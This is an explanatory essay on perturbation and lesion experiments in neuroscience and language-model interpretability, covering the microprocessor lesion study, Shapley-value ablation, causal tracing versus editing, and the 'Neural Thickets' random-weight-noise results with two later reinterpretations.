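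The experiment was also the equivalent of a weight overwrite rather than a knockout. The paper's results section describes removing transistors, but according to its methods section, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor's input high, which kept the transistor switched on. A transistor stuck on may send false signals to the rest of the chip, so some of the 1,946 transistors that stopped at least one game when forced on may not have been necessary for that game.

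Jonas and Kording write that their lesion results would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, for example by making it repeat a single mathematical operation. It would also have helped to know in advance that such chips contain adders, because they could then have looked for one.

### Replies to the microprocessor study

In the Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador said that the lesion experiment captured the central problem of his field: neuroscientists can assign functions to brain areas without understanding how the brain computes. An earlier parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, made a similar point. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged with a hammer, finds that those without a picture share damage to the video card,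 and correctly infers that the card is necessary, but she still doesn't know how it produces a picture.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) treats understanding as compression, so a successful account must be much shorter than the system and still preserve what matters about it. A complete simulation fails this test because it leaves nothing out. By the same standard, a table of 1.6 million tiles and their effects is data from which an explanation could be built, and a rule that predicts most of the table from a few numbers would be a step towards one.

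Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, partly blame testing one element at a time. They evolved a small network to play *Space Invaders*. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. They then removed each neuron and each connection separately.

Removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections hardly changed the score, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal. Fakhar and Hilgetag found that the most critical connections were those by which two neurons inhibited themselves and each other. A plausible explanation is that cutting the self-connection left neuron 0 active when it should have been inactive, so it sent harmful signals, whereas removing the whole neuron removed those signals too.

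To take combinations into account, they used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly. For each unit, it is the average of

score(S and the unit) − score(S)

where S is the set of units that come before it when all the units stand in random order. Suppose that A and B are perfect backups and the score is 1 if at least one of them is present. Whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of ½. Knocking them out one at a time would give both an effect of zero. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network.

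Fakhar and Hilgetag also found pairs of elements in which removing one restored what removing the other had disrupted. Neurologists call this the Sprague effect when it occurs with brain lesions. Row 161 of SmolLM2 is similar, because it is "necessary" only while row 749 is present.

Shapley values are hard to compute for a large language model. With 1,000 random orders, as Fakhar and Hilgetag used, scoring the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 2 7B would take about a million runs, or 850 GPU-hours at three seconds per run. Scoring the tiles would take about 1.3 million GPU-hours. Shapley values also average over many cases in which most of the units are missing, and a language model without half its heads may produce only gibberish. Averaging over small sets of removals that leave the model working would be more informative.

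### Locating a fact and editing it

If a perturbation could show where a model stores a fact, the same place should be the best one to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They located facts with causal tracing, which adds noise to the words that name a subject so that the model no longer gives the answer, then restores the normal activations in one place at a time. The fact is supposedly stored where restoration brings the answer back. The researchers then edited the same facts by changing MLP weights in different layers.

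Knowing where tracing had located a fact hardly helped to predict which layer was best to edit. Some layers were better than others for editing in general, and edits often succeeded in layers far from the place that tracing had identified.

The two experiments measure different things, which may explain the mismatch. Causal tracing shows where restoring a signal is enough to recover the old answer, while an edit shows where changing the weights is enough to produce a new one. Every layer writes to the same residual stream, so a layer can insert a new answer without having stored the old one. Whether an edit succeeds or fails therefore doesn't establish by itself where the old answer was stored.

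*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) defends localisation by separating the components where a model looks up a fact from those that merely affect the output. Edits to the lookup components held up better than edits to components found by output-based methods when the question took another form, and they were harder to reverse with further training. On this view, location matters for removing the old fact thoroughly, even though edits in many locations can change the answer to a question.

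In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given set of locations and found that edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as training the whole model. An edit at a suspected location should therefore be compared with edits at random locations, because its success is little evidence of localization if they do equally well.

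The 2026 experiments by Gröger and colleagues suggest why so many locations work. They replaced the LoRA adapter with a single learned vector per layer, which they added to every token of every prompt. Mean accuracy over the 17 tasks rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA. A constant vector can't hold a separate answer for each question, so the unchanged weights must have distinguished one question from another. The constant part of a LoRA adapter preserved 92% of the improvement on tasks such as copying the input or returning its last word, but only 74% on arbitrary ciphers and lookup tables, which the model could have learned only from the new training.

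### Random changes to every weight

In *Neural Thickets* (March 2026), Gan and Isola report that even changes with no chosen location can have task-specific effects. They added small random numbers to all of a model's weights at once, repeated this many times with different numbers, and tested each altered copy on a range of tasks. Many copies scored better than the original on at least one task.

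They call the share of such copies the solution density:

δ(m) = probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m

The density δ(m) is the fraction of altered copies whose score s on a task beats the original's by at least m. Each copy is made by adding Gaussian noise ε to the original weights θ, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for each weight in these measurements. If 120 of 1,000 copies beat the original by at least five percentage points, δ(5 points) is 0.12. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the density rose steadily with size.

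Gan and Isola also tested 500 altered copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. The copies that improved most on one task tended to do worse on others. To measure this, they ranked the copies on every task and computed

discordance = 1 − average correlation between the rankings for two tasks

A discordance near 0 means that the same copies do well on every task, and a discordance near 1 means that success on one task does not predict success on another. Discordance also rose with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that large models are surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists. Discordance alone cannot establish this, because scores that differed only by luck would also produce uncorrelated rankings and so a discordance near 1.

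Part of the improvement comes from better formatting, which has little to do with ability. On GSM8K, Gan and Isola took the 50 best of 3,000 altered copies of a three-billion-weight model and combined their answers by vote, which raised the score to 86.7%. Of the 1,319 questions, 19.0% were newly correct only because the answer now had the required format, while 12.3% had a wrong answer before and a right one afterwards. Formatting therefore accounts for about 61% of the newly correct answers. These figures imply that the original model scored only about 56%, yet the paper elsewhere reports 79.8%. The breakdown presumably used a stricter rule about format, so formatting's share could be quite different under a more lenient one.

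### Two reinterpretations

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, October 2026) reproduced the improvements and then altered less and less of the model. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6%. Altering all the weights and taking a vote among the best 50 copies raised this to 90.8%. Altering any single layer achieved much of the same gain, and altering just one component of the first layer achieved at least 85% of it.

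Finally, they left the weights unchanged and added a random number to the model's output score for each token in the vocabulary, using the same numbers at every step and for every prompt. Each set of numbers defined one "copy", and the best 50 copies again voted. On MATH-500, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for altering the weights. In a larger comparison under the original study's conditions, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better in three of the other six.

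Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting. Ordinary random sampling followed by a vote, without selection, reached 77.7% on MATH-500. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose unselected answers were often wrong. At the noise level in these experiments, a first-order estimate correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in the most probable token. This fits their account, because it means that most of the weight noise's immediate effect was a simple shift in the output scores.

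Their check on individual copies is more relevant to the idea of specialists. The best copy for Countdown beat the original by 11 points on the 200 questions used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. Luck could produce a gap this large. If true accuracy is 68%, a score on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.3 points, and the best of a few thousand independent scores would be 11 or 12 points too high. The copies were tested on the same questions, so their scores were not independent, but the calculation shows why the best copy has to be retested on new questions.

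These results don't rule out useful specialists near a model's weights, as Dufour and colleagues acknowledge. Their largest language model had seven billion weights, while Gan and Isola found the highest densities in larger models. Most of the comparisons also concern groups of 50 voting copies, whereas solution density describes individual copies.

Gröger and colleagues offered another explanation in November 2026. They think a model already has many abilities and that a push in roughly the right direction brings one out. Random noise sometimes provides such a push. If so, noise should succeed more often for behaviours that tolerate an imprecise push. They measured this tolerance by rotating and rescaling the learned vectors. Typically, a vector kept at least 90% of its effect when rotated by up to 34 degrees.

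They then made 300 randomly altered copies at several noise levels, kept the best 20, and tested those on new prompts. On GSM8K, some of the kept copies still beat the original on the new prompts in 12 of 18 models. For nine other behaviours, such as answering in a particular language, the search's success correlated with tolerance at 0.43 in the eight models where it found anything. Across all the models, the search succeeded in none of the least tolerant quarter of cases and in only 17% of the most tolerant quarter, even though an imprecise change to the weights would have been enough in the most tolerant cases.

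The two explanations differ over where the useful change happens. Dufour and colleagues emphasise the output scores, while Gröger and colleagues emphasise the model's internal state. In both explanations, the noise affects how the model uses abilities it already has, and the altered weights need not contain those abilities.

A task-specific change in behaviour does not by itself show that the model computes the task in the altered weights. Adding noise to every weight can raise the score on a chosen task, and so can adding a bias to the output scores, which changes no weights at all. This caution applies most to overwrites and to perturbations that improve performance. A small knockout that reliably removes one ability, when matched knockouts in the same layer do not, is much stronger evidence of a local dependence. Even then, the unit could be relaying a signal, setting the answer format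 or holding a constant that the computation needs. One simple control is to add a constant bias to the output scores and check whether it produces the same change. If it does, the experimenter has no reason yet to credit the unit with a more specific role.

### What screens do well

Many of these objections apply only to how a hit is interpreted, so they don't make screening less useful. Like a genetic screen, a weight screen needs no prior hypothesis. This is an advantage in a language model, where guesses based on human categories such as "law" or "grammar" may not match how the model's computation is organised.

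Screens also provide causal evidence, because a lesion at least shows whether the behaviour depends on the lesioned part. *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques in animals, explains that brain activity that changes with behaviour is only correlated with it, and that confirming a cause requires interfering with the region. Recording a model's activations has the same limitation. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they knew from the chip's design that these transistors did not directly control brightness.

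Language models are also better suited to screening than brains are, because the experimenter can choose prompts that isolate a single step, such as picking the right closing bracket. This is close to the control over running code that Jonas and Kording wanted.

Some unexplained hits have led to explanations. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* attributed the damage from changing coordinate 2,100 of Llama 2 13B to a region for language. A few months later, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations at that coordinate. The original perturbation had found something important, though "linguistic region" was probably the wrong name for it.
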